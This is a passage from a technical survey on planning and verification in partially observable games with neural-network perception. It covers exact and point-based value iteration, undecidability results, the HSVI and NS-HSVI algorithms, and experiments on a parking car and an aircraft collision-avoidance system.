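where R_a(s) is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and o is the observation that s′ produces. The belief does not appear in this formula, so the plan has a fixed payoff in each state, and averaging those payoffs gives its worth under any belief.

This still holds when beliefs are updated by Bayes' rule. The update divides by the probability of the observation, but the backup weights each observation by that same probability, so the two cancel. In the crossing example, the label "very likely" had probability 0.38, and the updated belief placed the pedestrian in the road with probability 0.24/0.38. If a plan loses 10 when the pedestrian is in the road, this case contributes 0.38 × (0.24/0.38) × (−10) = −2.4, the same as multiplying the original 0.24 by −10.

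The new function α′ is also piecewise constant, because we can cut the state space into regions just as in the fully observed game. Yan and colleagues prove that a backup turns any P-PWLC function into another one, and that repeated backups converge to the true value function. Each backup is therefore a finite computation, even though the space of beliefs is infinite-dimensional. In a later paper on partially observable games, they prove that backups preserve a similar form when the opponent is fully informed.

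The limit may require infinitely many α-functions. It is still convex and continuous in the belief. If L and U are the smallest and largest rewards divided by 1 − β, Yan and colleagues show that the values of two beliefs b and b′ differ by at most

½ (U − L) ∫ |b(x) − b′(x)| dx

In the game on a line, U − L = 2. Moving a tenth of the belief from one region to another makes the integral 0.2, so the value changes by at most 0.2. The bound cannot usefully compare two beliefs that each put all their probability on a different point, because it counts them as completely different even if the points are a millimetre apart. No bound based on distance alone could do better, since a millimetre can separate a state labelled "near" from one labelled "far".

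### How fast exact value iteration grows

A new plan combines any action with any choice of old plan for each observation. With |A| actions and |O| observations, the number of α-functions therefore grows as

|Γₖ₊₁| = |A| · |Γₖ|^|O|

With 2 actions and 3 observations, the first four backups of a single function that is zero everywhere give 2, 16, 8,192 and about 1.1 trillion α-functions, and a fifth would give about 2.7 × 10³⁶. The parking car without an opponent has up to five actions and 2 × 16 = 32 combinations of preferred spot and perceived cell. If we ignore which combinations the car can reach in one move, the second backup gives 5³³ functions, or about 10²³.

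A program can prune any α-function that is not needed under any belief. In the version of the line game without an opponent, it can drop the even mix, because the mix's payoff is always the average of the payoffs for moving up and moving down, so one of those moves is at least as good. To check a function, the program first cuts all the functions into regions along a common set of borders. Only the probability that a belief gives each region then matters, so the program can use linear programming to search for region probabilities under which the function beats all the others.

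Pruning helps a great deal in some problems, but not in all of them. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, point out that the value function can have exponentially many linear pieces even over a finite horizon. (POMDP is the usual abbreviation for a partially observable Markov decision process.)

The number of regions also grows. In the line game, the α-function for moving down has four regions over the interval [0, 4], and the one for moving up has six. Later backups can split these regions further, as in the doubling game. Exact value iteration with hidden states must handle both kinds of growth, since each of its many α-functions has its own regions. Yan and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is feasible in principle but does not scale.

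### Questions that no algorithm can settle

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct answer to every instance, however long it runs.

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. It also proves that the corresponding questions about strategies in infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable, with or without discounting.

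The proof adapts a known result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a string of symbols, and each symbol moves it at random among finitely many states. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string brings it to an accepting state with probability above a threshold. A string of symbols is like a plan for an agent that receives no useful observations.

A finite automaton with random transitions can store unlimited information, even with only two states. Let p be the probability that it is in the accepting state. Suppose that reading the symbol 0 moves the automaton out of that state half the time, which changes p to p/2, and that reading 1 moves it in half the time, which changes p to (1 + p)/2. Starting from p = 0, the string 110 gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011, and the digits after the point are the string in reverse. The probability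 therefore records everything the automaton has read. With a few more states, an automaton can compare two such records, which is enough to encode problems already known to be undecidable.

A neuro-symbolic model can simulate any finite POMDP by representing each hidden state as a separate point on a line and using a network that assigns each point the required label. The undecidability results for POMDPs therefore also apply to neuro-symbolic models.

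Later papers show more precisely what is possible and what is not. The table combines results from Fijalkow and colleagues; Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026); *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*; and *Revealing POMDPs* (2025). All the results concern a single agent with finitely many hidden states.

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Can the expected reward over a fixed number of rounds reach c? | Decidable, PSPACE-complete |
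| Can the expected discounted reward exceed c? | Undecidable, but we can approximate the value to any accuracy |
| Can the probability of ever reaching a target exceed c? | Undecidable, and no algorithm can approximate the best probability to within 1/3 |
| Can the agent reach the target with probability exactly 1? | Decidable, EXPTIME-complete |
| Can the agent make that probability arbitrarily close to 1? | Undecidable |
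| What is the best probability of staying safe forever? | We can approximate it to any accuracy |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the input size. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

The discounted case is undecidable only because the value can exactly equal c. An algorithm can compute narrower and narrower intervals around the value and stop once an interval lies entirely above or below c, so it runs forever only if the value equals c. If an engineer accepts either answer when the value is between 0.98 and 0.99, the algorithm always finishes. For conditional value-at-risk, which averages over only the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction of the total, Latha and colleagues prove that the problem is also undecidable but the value can be approximated.

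For undiscounted reachability, approximation is impossible in general, but Fijalkow and colleagues identify a class of POMDPs where it is possible. In these, the previous state, the action and the new observation together determine the new state, so once an agent knows the exact state, it never loses track of it. The parking car nearly satisfies this condition if the cell borders are straight and the car starts from one of finitely many known positions. It sometimes drifts upwards when it moves sideways, but the new cell nearly always reveals whether this happened. With irregular borders, both outcomes could produce the same label, and the car would lose track of its position.

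Undecidability can also arise without hidden states or probabilities. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, study a ReLU network that receives the environment state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to one of a bounded number of next states, following piecewise linear rules. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it satisfies a reachability property that sets no limit on the number of steps.

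Here the real-valued state can play the role that the belief played for Madani and colleagues. In the doubling game, each round reveals one more binary digit of x. More complicated piecewise linear rules can also write digits, so a single real number can serve as unlimited memory. Yan and colleagues study equilibria only over a finite horizon, citing this theorem and the open question of whether infinite-horizon equilibria always exist.

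An undecidable problem can still have many solvable instances. Hosseini and colleagues prove that verifying unbounded requirements is undecidable in general for systems of neural agents with memory, but they also verify some of these requirements. One of their methods searches for an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state and that no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system always stays safe. A failed search doesn't show whether the system is safe.

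### When a value may not exist

A single agent always has a value, the best expected reward it can achieve or approach. In a zero-sum game, the lower and upper values can differ.

The two agree in the fully observed game, where each state has its own finite matrix game. With hidden information, the states cannot be treated separately, because the uninformed player makes one choice for all the states it cannot distinguish, while an informed opponent can choose differently in each. With uncountably many states, even an opponent with two actions has infinitely many ways to play a single round, so a theorem about finite matrices no longer applies.

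Yan and colleagues warn that a zero-sum partially observable game on an uncountable state space may have no value, so they assume that one exists in their one-sided theory. Without a value, there would be a gap between what the maximiser can secure and what the minimiser can enforce, and no amount of computation could bring valid lower and upper bounds together.

The value provably exists for particle beliefs, under which the game starts from one of finitely many exact points. Each player has finitely many actions, and each move has finitely many possible outcomes, so the first n rounds form an ordinary finite game, which has a value. If no reward exceeds R in size and the discount factor is β, all later rounds together change the payoff by at most βⁿR/(1 − β). The gap between the two players' guarantees is therefore at most twice this amount, which tends to zero as n grows, so the gap is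 zero. The assumption that the value exists matters for beliefs spread over a continuum, such as the uniform belief over all "near" states.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The argument for particle beliefs also works if neither player sees the state, but calculating the value becomes much harder. Suppose the pedestrian at the crossing does not know the car's speed and has only an impression of it, such as "slow" or "fast". To update its belief about the pedestrian's position, the car needs the probability that the pedestrian steps out. That probability depends on the pedestrian's impressions so far, which the car has not observed, and on what the pedestrian believes about the car's label, because the label influences how the car will drive. The pedestrian faces the same problem in reverse. Each player therefore needs nested beliefs, which are beliefs about the other's beliefs, about the other's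 beliefs about its own, and so on without end.

Each player can avoid the regress by tracking the other's possible private histories, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If a player has 2 actions and 3 percepts, each round adds one of 6 combinations, so there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible histories after ten rounds. A belief is then a probability distribution over these histories together with the environment state.

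Yan and colleagues restrict their model to one-sided games, where one player sees everything, including the other's actions and percepts, because that player can then reconstruct the other's belief.

Latha and colleagues show that, despite nested beliefs, discounted values can be approximated to any accuracy in finite turn-based games where both sides have partial information. They also prove that these games are equivalent to robust POMDPs, in which the agent knows only a range for each transition probability and optimizes for the worst case. A designer who is unsure of the probabilities in a single-agent model may therefore face the same difficulties as in a game.

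### Finite horizons and the price of discounting

Fixing the number of rounds in advance makes the problem decidable. For a single agent in a finite model, an algorithm can explore the tree of possible actions and observations one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch in memory, so the problem is in PSPACE provided the number of rounds is not exponentially large. But the tree has exponentially many branches, so the search can still take exponential time.

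This search does not carry over directly to a game between two uninformed players. A player must act the same way on all branches it cannot tell apart, so the algorithm cannot solve each branch separately. Latha and colleagues show that the finite-horizon problem for such games is decidable and at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, but they give no matching upper bound.

For non-probabilistic games between agents with neural perception, Akintunde and colleagues place the complexity of verification over a bounded number of steps between PSPACE and coNEXPTIME. The upper bound means that whenever a property fails, there is evidence of the failure that can be checked in exponential time.

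This hardness can arise even without hidden information. *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (Gutierrez, 2026) studies games in which the players control true-or-false variables, see all past choices and rely on neural estimates of whether their goals are met. Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium that remains stable after every possible history is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon, even if the neural estimates are always certain. Gutierrez expects the infinite-horizon version to be undecidable in general but does not prove it.

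Approximate solutions can also be hard to compute in the worst case. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) uses a classical construction that turns a logical formula with p variables into a POMDP. Some strategy has an expected payoff of at least 0 if the formula is true, and every strategy has an expected payoff of at most −(1/2)^(p/2) if it is false. Distinguishing the two cases is PSPACE-hard, but the gap is about one in a million for 40 variables, so this argument proves hardness only for very accurate approximations.

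Discounting lets us use a finite horizon to approximate an infinite one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rounds after the first n add between 0 and βⁿ/(1 − β) in total. In the game on a line, the two-stage value is 0.15, so the infinite-horizon value under the uniform belief lies between 0.15 and 0.65. We can also calculate the infinite-horizon value exactly, because mixing evenly is always optimal in this game. Averaging the exact values of the "near" states gives 39/140, or about 0.279. The bound on later rewards does not depend on the number of states, so it also holds for a continuous environment and for a game with nested beliefs.

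The amount of computation depends on the required accuracy and on β. In the line game, we need 8 rounds to bring the error below 0.01. In the version without an opponent, which has two actions and two labels, 8 exact backups without pruning would produce 2²⁵⁵ α-functions (about 6 × 10⁷⁶), which together give the best plan for every possible belief. Finding the value of just one starting belief requires considering only 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of actions and labels, which a laptop can do in moments.

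Even starting from a single belief leaves too many sequences to examine when β is close to 1. With β = 0.9, the same accuracy takes 66 rounds, and an agent with 2 actions and 3 observations has about 2 × 10⁵¹ possible sequences of actions and observations. Many of these lead to similar beliefs or have little effect on the value, so point-based methods perform backups only at selected beliefs and reuse the resulting α-functions at all the others.

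## Point-based approximation for a single agent with neural perception

A point-based backup works on one belief at a time, so it does not try every combination of old α-functions. For each action and each observation that might follow, it selects the old α-function with the highest average under the updated belief. It then combines them into one new function per action and keeps the best one. Each belief therefore adds at most one α-function, however many observations there are.

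Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, describe point-based value iteration (PBVI), which dates from 2003. It alternates rounds of backups with rounds that add new beliefs, mostly ones the agent could reach from its starting belief. If the first α-function is low enough, the result is always a lower bound, because leaving out a plan can only lower the maximum. The error is at most

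(R_max − R_min) · δ/(1 − β)²

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and δ is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest selected one. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, so it never exceeds 2.

This formula gives no useful error bound when the state space is continuous. For any finite set of selected beliefs, some point has probability zero under all of them, and a belief that puts all its probability on that point is at distance 2 from each. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives an error bound of 8, although no plan can earn a total discounted reward above 2.

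### Searching between two bounds

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) adds an upper bound, which shows how far a result could be from the best possible. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012; first presented in 2004) stores the lower bound as a set of α-functions, as in PBVI. The upper bound needs a different form, because it must fall as it improves, and adding a function to a maximum can never lower it. HSVI instead stores beliefs, each paired with an upper limit on its value. Since the value function is convex, a mixture of stored beliefs is worth no more than the same mixture of their limits. If certainty of one state is worth at most 10 and certainty of another at most 4, an even chance of the two is worth at most 7.

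Each search follows one path of play from the starting belief and always takes the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is poor, further updates lower its upper bound until another action has a higher one. Selecting by the lower bound would be unsafe, because updates only raise lower bounds and the search could keep choosing a poor action forever. The search then follows the observation for which the gap between the bounds most exceeds the permitted gap, with the excess weighted by the observation's probability.

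If the target gap at the start is ε, the permitted gap after t rounds is ε/βᵗ, because discounting multiplies its effect on the starting gap by βᵗ. Once a path reaches a belief whose gap is within this limit, the algorithm returns along the path and updates both bounds at every belief on it. Smith and Simmons prove that the search always finishes. For a finite model with two actions, two observations, β = 0.5, an initial gap of 2 and a target of 0.01, their worst-case formula gives 699,048 updates. This is far smaller than the 2²⁵⁵ α-functions of exact value iteration without pruning.

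*Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) describes a second version of HSVI that starts from tighter bounds and avoids linear programs. This version ran up to a thousand times faster than the first.

*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) concentrates on the beliefs that an agent would reach under optimal play. Approximating the value is NP-hard even when these beliefs occupy only a small part of the belief space, but it is easy given a list of beliefs that covers them, so most of the difficulty is in finding the right beliefs. SARSOP looks for them by using the values of similar beliefs to predict which paths are worth extending. It is one of the fastest point-based solvers, but Yan and colleagues note that its aggressive pruning means it is not guaranteed to converge.

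Discounting lets these searches stop at a finite depth. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) adapts HSVI to bound the probability of ever reaching a target, and proves that both bounds stay valid. But no algorithm can approximate that probability in every model, so no such search can always close the gap between the bounds.

### Bounds over a continuous state space

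All these algorithms need a finite set of states. Yan and colleagues developed NS-HSVI for the single-agent neuro-symbolic model. It keeps the search procedure and changes both bounds.

The lower bound is the maximum over a growing set of piecewise constant α-functions. The first function is constant, and its value is the total reward the agent can guarantee by repeating one action, assuming that action's worst reward in every round. Each update adds the function that a point-based backup produces at the current belief. To save computation, the algorithm computes this function only on percept regions with positive probability under the belief. Everywhere else it sets the function to L, the smallest total reward that any plan could receive.

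This bound stays valid because each value of the new function is either L or the immediate reward of an action plus discounted values from old α-functions. If no old function exceeds the value its plan achieves, neither does the new one. Adding it to the set can therefore raise the maximum, but not above the true value.

For the upper bound, HSVI's convexity argument is not enough, since no finite set of stored beliefs can produce every belief over a continuum by mixing. NS-HSVI therefore adds a penalty for the distance between the belief in question and the nearest useful mixture. If the stored pairs are (bᵢ, yᵢ), the upper bound at a belief b is

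V_ub(b) = the smallest value of Σ λᵢyᵢ + K(b, Σ λᵢbᵢ)

over all weights λᵢ that are nonnegative and add up to 1. Only pairs with the same local state and percept as b take part. The penalty K must be at least as large as the continuity bound from the previous section, ½(U − L) ∫ |b(x) − b′(x)| dx, where U is the largest total reward.

An update backs up the current upper bound at b and stores the result as a new pair. Larger future values never produce a smaller present value, so the result is at least what backing up the true value function would give, which is the true value of b. For any other belief, convexity limits the value of a mixture of stored beliefs to Σ λᵢyᵢ, and the continuity bound limits the difference between the belief's value and the mixture's value to K. With a new pair, the minimum is taken over more mixtures, so the upper bound never rises.

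For example, suppose the game on a line has no opponent, the network outputs "far" on (2, 3.5), β = 0.5 and U − L = 2. If the algorithm has proved a limit of 0.8 for the uniform belief on [0, 2], then the limit for the uniform belief on [0, 1.9] is 0.9, because the integral and the penalty are both 0.1. For the uniform belief on [0, 1], the penalty is 1 and the limit rises to 1.8.

Yan and colleagues prove that NS-HSVI, when it can compute all quantities exactly, stops after finitely many steps with bounds that contain the true value and differ by at most ε. A strategy that looks one step ahead using the lower bound is then within ε of optimal.

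The algorithm starts with an upper bound of U at every stored belief. Smith and Simmons start with a smaller value, which they get by solving the problem as if the agent could see the state, because an agent with that information can do at least as well. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) obtains even smaller starting values for SARSOP from the beliefs an agent can hold one step after knowing the state. These techniques are for finite models, but value iteration over regions could supply a similar starting bound for NS-HSVI.

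Another extension covers rewards that depend on the belief itself, such as a bonus for being certain. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) shows that if such a reward changes at a limited rate as the belief changes, so does the value. HSVI can then again build piecewise linear bounds.

### The region backup on one interval

A new α-function must assign a value to each of infinitely many states. Yan and colleagues compute the function with the image-split-preimage-product backup, which divides each percept region into pieces so that the function is constant on each piece.

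To see every step, suppose that "up" now moves x by 1 with probability 0.8 and by only 0.5 with probability 0.2. The player has observed "near", has a uniform belief on [0, 2] and chooses "up". For both percepts that might follow, the best stored function is the α-function for moving up from the previous section:

| x | [0, 1] | (1, 2] | (2, 2.5) | [2.5, 3] | (3, 3.5) | [3.5, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
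| α(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The first three steps treat the two possible moves separately.

| Step | Move of 1 | Move of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image: push [0, 2] forward | [1, 3] | [0.5, 2.5] |
| Split by percept | [1, 2] and (2, 3] | [0.5, 2] and (2, 2.5] |
| Split by α-function | {1}, (1, 2], (2, 2.5), [2.5, 3] | [0.5, 1], (1, 2], (2, 2.5), {2.5} |
| Preimage: pull the pieces back | {0}, (0, 1], (1, 1.5), [1.5, 2] | [0, 0.5], (0.5, 1.5], (1.5, 2), {2} |

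The percept split comes first because the player learns the new percept before continuing and may follow a different plan after "near" than after "far". Each percept's part of the image is therefore generally cut along the borders of a different α-function.

The product step intersects the two lists in the last row, and would also intersect them with the reward regions if the reward varied within [0, 2]. Apart from the single points 0, 1.5 and 2, the result is four intervals. One state from each interval is enough to compute that interval's value, which is the immediate reward of 0 plus half the expected α-value.

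| Piece | α after a move of 1 | α after a move of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5] | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| (1.5, 2) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.55 |

The single points get the values 0, 0.45 and 0.5. These values don't change the average under a uniform belief, but an agent that is certain of being at 1.5 needs the correct value there. The new function averages 0.4125 under the uniform belief. On [3.5, 4], where the network also outputs "near", the belief is zero, so the algorithm uses L = 0 without further computation.

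A backup at a single point processes the same whole interval, but the α-functions it chooses may be worse for other states. An agent certain that x = 0.6 cannot observe "far" after moving up, so the algorithm may attach any α-function to that percept. If it picks the one for moving down, which equals 1 on (2, 2.5), the new value on (1, 1.5) is 0.45 instead of 0.65. Both values are valid lower bounds, but 0.45 is a weaker bound for an agent that turns out to be at 1.2.

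### Particle beliefs and region beliefs

The search also has to store beliefs and update them exactly. Yan and colleagues do this in two ways.

A particle belief is a list of exact points with weights. To update it, the algorithm moves each point, runs the network on the new point, discards the points whose label differs from the observed one and rescales the remaining weights. Averages over the belief are short sums, and a linear program computes the upper bound. Any starting list can lead to only finitely many points in a fixed number of rounds, although that number can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

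A region belief is uniform over each of several regions, which may overlap. To update it, the algorithm computes the image of each region, cuts the image along the network's borders and keeps the parts with the observed label. In the example above, suppose the next label is "far". The larger move contributes (2, 3] with density 0.4, and the smaller one contributes (2, 2.5] with density 0.1. Their total probability is 0.45, so the updated density is about 1.11 up to 2.5 and 0.89 above it. Averages require the volumes of intersections, which take much more computation than sums.

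To keep a belief in this form, each possible move must be invertible on each of finitely many pieces, and must stretch or shrink volume by a constant factor on each. Sending x to x² breaks the second condition, because a uniform belief on [0, 1] would become denser towards 0. A wall that stops movement past x = 4 breaks the first, because a whole interval of states could collapse onto that point.

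The upper bound for region beliefs also has a weaker guarantee. The exact calculation requires many intersections, so Yan and colleagues use only the part of the state space where the most heavily weighted overlapping regions intersect. The result is exact for a belief with one region. For a belief with several regions, their proof requires the belief to be denser than the mixture throughout that part.

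Particle beliefs can fail completely if the true state is missing from the list. Suppose the list contains only 0.25 and 0.75, but the true state is 1.25. After a move of 1, the network outputs "far", but it would output "near" for both particles. The observed label therefore has probability zero under the belief, so Bayes' rule would divide by zero. Robotics software usually avoids this by drawing fresh particles, but Yan and colleagues found that the usual method needs many particles here. A region belief on [0, 2] avoids the problem because it includes the true state from the start.

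### When a few points replace a region

We cannot use the continuity bound to judge whether particles approximate a region belief accurately. Suppose we place 10,000 evenly spaced particles on [0, 2]. The uniform belief gives them a total probability of zero, because finitely many points have no length. The integral of |b − b′| is therefore 2, its largest possible value, and the penalty is the full U − L. A single particle at 0 gets the same penalty. In the earlier example, the limit of 0.8 for the uniform belief becomes 2.8 for either set of particles, which is worse than the obvious limit of 2.

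Two particle beliefs that have no points in common also get the full penalty, so upper bounds carry over between particle beliefs only where play returns to the same points. This happens often in the parking model, where every move has length 1.

The lower bound offers a more useful comparison. For the function computed above, particles at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 give an average of 0.4125, the same as the uniform belief, because each of the four intervals contains one particle. Four particles in (0, 0.5] would give 0.2. For a finite list of plans, we can bound the error by comparing the probability the two beliefs assign to each region. The true value function may need infinitely many plans with ever smaller regions, so this comparison doesn't apply to it.

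Particles can also make an agent too certain. Suppose every move has length exactly 1 and the particles are 0.4 and 1.6. After "up" and the label "far", the agent is sure that x = 2.6. From there, both moves lead to "near", so the agent has no immediate reason to prefer either. But after the same move and label, a belief that started as uniform on [0, 2] would cover all of (2, 3]. In the lower half of that interval, moving up again keeps the label "far", while moving down loses it.

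*Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, 2022) bounds the error of replacing a continuous model with a finite random sample of particles. The guarantee is statistical and depends on the number of particles, and the experiments of Yan and colleagues start from only three to six.

### Parking and collision avoidance

Yan and colleagues tested a Python prototype on the parking car without an opponent and on an aircraft with a collision avoidance system. The parking network for the 4-by-4 square has one hidden layer of 14 ReLUs, and its exact preimage consists of 62 polygons for 16 percepts. An 8-by-8 version has 15 ReLUs, 64 percepts and four obstacles. The car receives 1,000 in every round in which the network perceives it to be at its single target spot. With β = 0.8, reaching the spot after k moves and staying there is worth 5,000 × 0.8ᵏ.

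In the aircraft model, the state consists of the relative altitude, the climb rate and the time until the two aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. The other aircraft climbs at a constant 30 feet per second. Each of the nine advisory networks has a single hidden layer of 16 ReLUs, far smaller than the networks Akintunde and colleagues verified. As in the two-aircraft game, the pilot can ignore an advisory but may then trust the system less. The penalty for being within 100 feet of the other aircraft's altitude in the last second is 1,000.

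The next table gives the main results. "Regions" counts the polytopes in all the α-functions together.

| Model | Starting belief | Searches | Time | Regions | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 4 × 4, no obstacle | 5 particles | 11 | 36 s | 42,224 | 2047.9989 | 2048.0000 |
| | 1 region | 15 | 99 s | 36,467 | 2047.9992 | 2048.0000 |
| Parking, 8 × 8, four obstacles | 3 particles | 174 | 1,820 s | 1,410,799 | 343.5969 | 343.5974 |
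| | 5 particles | 119 | 1,337 s | 547,753 | 343.5970 | 343.5974 |
| | 1 region | 59 | 2,075 s | 550,685 | 343.5964 | 343.5974 |
| Aircraft, 3 actions | 5 particles | 43 | 476 s | 278,447 | −1.2398 | 0.0 |
| | 1 region | 10 | 995 s | 22,919 | −0.0715 | 0.0 |
| Aircraft, 15 actions | 5 particles | 15 | 358 s | 30,003 | −0.9874 | 0.0 |
| | 1 region | 7 | 2,419 s | 21,102 | −0.6133 | 0.0 |

The upper bounds in the parking results can be checked by hand. They equal the value of reaching the spot in four moves on the small square (5,000 × 0.8⁴ = 2,048) and in twelve on the large one (5,000 × 0.8¹² ≈ 343.5974). The remaining gaps between the lower and upper bounds are about 0.001, the accuracy that Yan and colleagues requested.

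The aircraft results are less precise. Every reward in this model is zero or negative, so the upper bound of 0 is its starting value and only the lower bound is informative. The requested accuracy was 0.1, but among the eight aircraft runs Yan and colleagues report, only the region belief with three actions has a gap between the bounds that small, and the largest gap is 1.24. The paths they traced from the computed strategies avoided the collision zone, in some cases narrowly.

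Region beliefs took longer in every row above, because they usually cover more percept regions and each update requires computing intersections and volumes. More actions did not always slow the search, since the 15-action runs started closer to the possible collision and had fewer states to reach. Running times generally rose with the discount factor.

The strategies show how the agent acts without knowing its position. In one 4-by-4 test with an obstacle, the car could be at any of three points. When the penalty for hitting the obstacle was 1,000, the car drove straight up from all three under the computed strategy, although this could cause a collision, because later parking rewards made up for the penalty. When the penalty was 5,000, the car avoided the obstacle and began by going left. At two of the three points the edge of the square blocked this move, so a car that knew it was at either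 of them would not have made it.

The aircraft strategies with 15 actions followed the advisories at most a third of the time. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the large number of equally good strategies, not to bad advice. The pilot often descended faster than advised and then slowed the descent, which still increased the separation.

### Disturbed beliefs and the comparison with SARSOP

The starting belief used for planning may differ from the agent's belief when it starts to act, for example because of a measurement error. Yan and colleagues tested the effect of such differences by shifting the starting points by various distances and recalculating the lower bound from the stored α-functions, averaging over 100 samples. The region-based bound was at least as high as the particle-based one in every case. This fits how the two backups work, since a particle backup chooses its functions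 for a few exact points, while a region backup takes the surrounding states into account.

They also compared particle-based NS-HSVI with SARSOP on the 4-by-4 square without obstacles. SARSOP needs a finite model, so they listed all the points the car could reach from its starting points in four moves. A second version used six moves, which in this example are enough to reach every point the car can ever visit. To value a shifted belief, they gave each shifted particle the value of the nearest listed point.

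SARSOP was faster because it did not manipulate polytopes. For small shifts, NS-HSVI gave lower bounds at least as high as SARSOP's, since its α-functions already had values for the states around each point. The four-move version of SARSOP could lose a lot of value because states with high rewards were missing from its model. In general, the nearest listed point may be across a border and have a higher value than the true state, so this way of using SARSOP does not guarantee a lower bound. In this test, both methods' bounds were valid when checked against the optimal values for the shifted beliefs.

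### Cameras and uncertain classifiers

NS-HSVI requires the label to be a known function of a few state variables. A camera image also depends on light, weather and background, which no practical state description includes. Recent methods for systems with cameras estimate from data how perception behaves, and most use a finite set of states.

*Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale et al., 2026) combines HSVI with an image classifier that outputs a probability for each state. To update the belief, the method multiplies each state's probability from the classifier by the probability predicted from the previous belief and action, then normalizes the results. If the classifier's probabilities are exact, this is the correct Bayesian update. In a 5-by-5 grid where every cell shows a different kind of flower, the method scored 56.6, compared with 57.8 for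 perfect perception and 24.3 when the planner ignored the images.

The method performed worse on corrupted images of traffic lights because the classifier was often confidently wrong about them. The planner has a rule for disregarding uncertain classifications, but this rule cannot detect high-confidence errors. HSVI's bounds therefore hold for the planning model but are not guaranteed to hold for arbitrary camera images.

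*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) allows for estimation error. It uses labelled data to compute an interval for the probability of each label in each state. Many beliefs can then fit the same observations, and the method encloses all of them in a larger set. It permits an action only if, under every belief in that set, the action is safe with at least a chosen probability. With high probability over the training data, this guarantees safety for a limited number of steps. The calculation was too slow for the largest models in the paper, and a faster version based on sampling does not have the same guarantee.

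*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* also uses intervals, in a model of an automatic braking system. Its tests include the object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) works with continuous movement and computes high-confidence limits on the perception error. Because the error often varies with the state, the method computes a separate limit for each region of the state space, which makes the analysis less pessimistic than a single limit would.

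## One player with neural perception against a fully informed opponent

NS-HSVI, the point-based method for a single agent, requires the probability of every next state. When a pedestrian decides freely whether to cross, those probabilities are unknown, so the car needs a strategy that works whatever the pedestrian does. The one-sided game models this situation under the strong assumption that the pedestrian is fully informed.

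Player 1, the maximiser, perceives the world through the neural network and knows only its own local states, percepts and actions. Player 2, the minimiser, sees everything, including all past actions. But the players move at the same time, so player 2 does not know which action player 1 is about to take.

### Why give the opponent full information

One reason to assume a fully informed opponent is caution. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone defending a computer network. The defender does not know which machines the attacker controls. The attacker may also have inside information, so the defender cannot tell how much the attacker knows. Assuming that the attacker knows everything covers all the possibilities.

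The other reason is that nested beliefs disappear, because player 2 knows the state and can reconstruct player 1's belief. Without this simplification, a solver has to compare strategies that depend on whole private histories. A player who chooses between two actions in each of five rounds and sees one of two percepts between rounds has 2³¹ fixed strategies, or about two billion. With six rounds, the number rises to 2⁶³.

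This line of work began with finite games. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) gave a value iteration algorithm for a pursuer who cannot see a perfectly informed evader. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) adapted HSVI to one-sided games in general. By 2020 the method could solve games with up to 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions. Yan and colleagues extended it to continuous environments and neural perception.

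The value of the one-sided game is a guaranteed minimum for the player with the network, even though real opponents also have incomplete information. A fully informed opponent can ignore what it sees, so it has every strategy available to a less informed one. If player 1 has a strategy worth at least 5 against every fully informed opponent, that strategy is also worth at least 5 against every less informed opponent.

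The floor can be far below what player 1 would get against a less informed opponent. Suppose player 1 is a pursuer who is equally likely to be in either of two rooms that its network cannot tell apart, and an evader must now hide in one of them. Capture is worth 100. An evader who can see the pursuer picks the other room, so the value is 0. An evader who cannot see the pursuer is caught half the time, so the pursuer gets 50 on average. The upper bound on the value does not limit what the pursuer can get against this second evader, and a low value does not prove that player 1 would do badly in practice.

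A fully informed opponent can also represent what a designer doesn't know about the world. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) studies planning when several models of the world are possible. It uses one-sided games and defines a strategy's value as its worst-case expected reward.

### A stage game solved by hand

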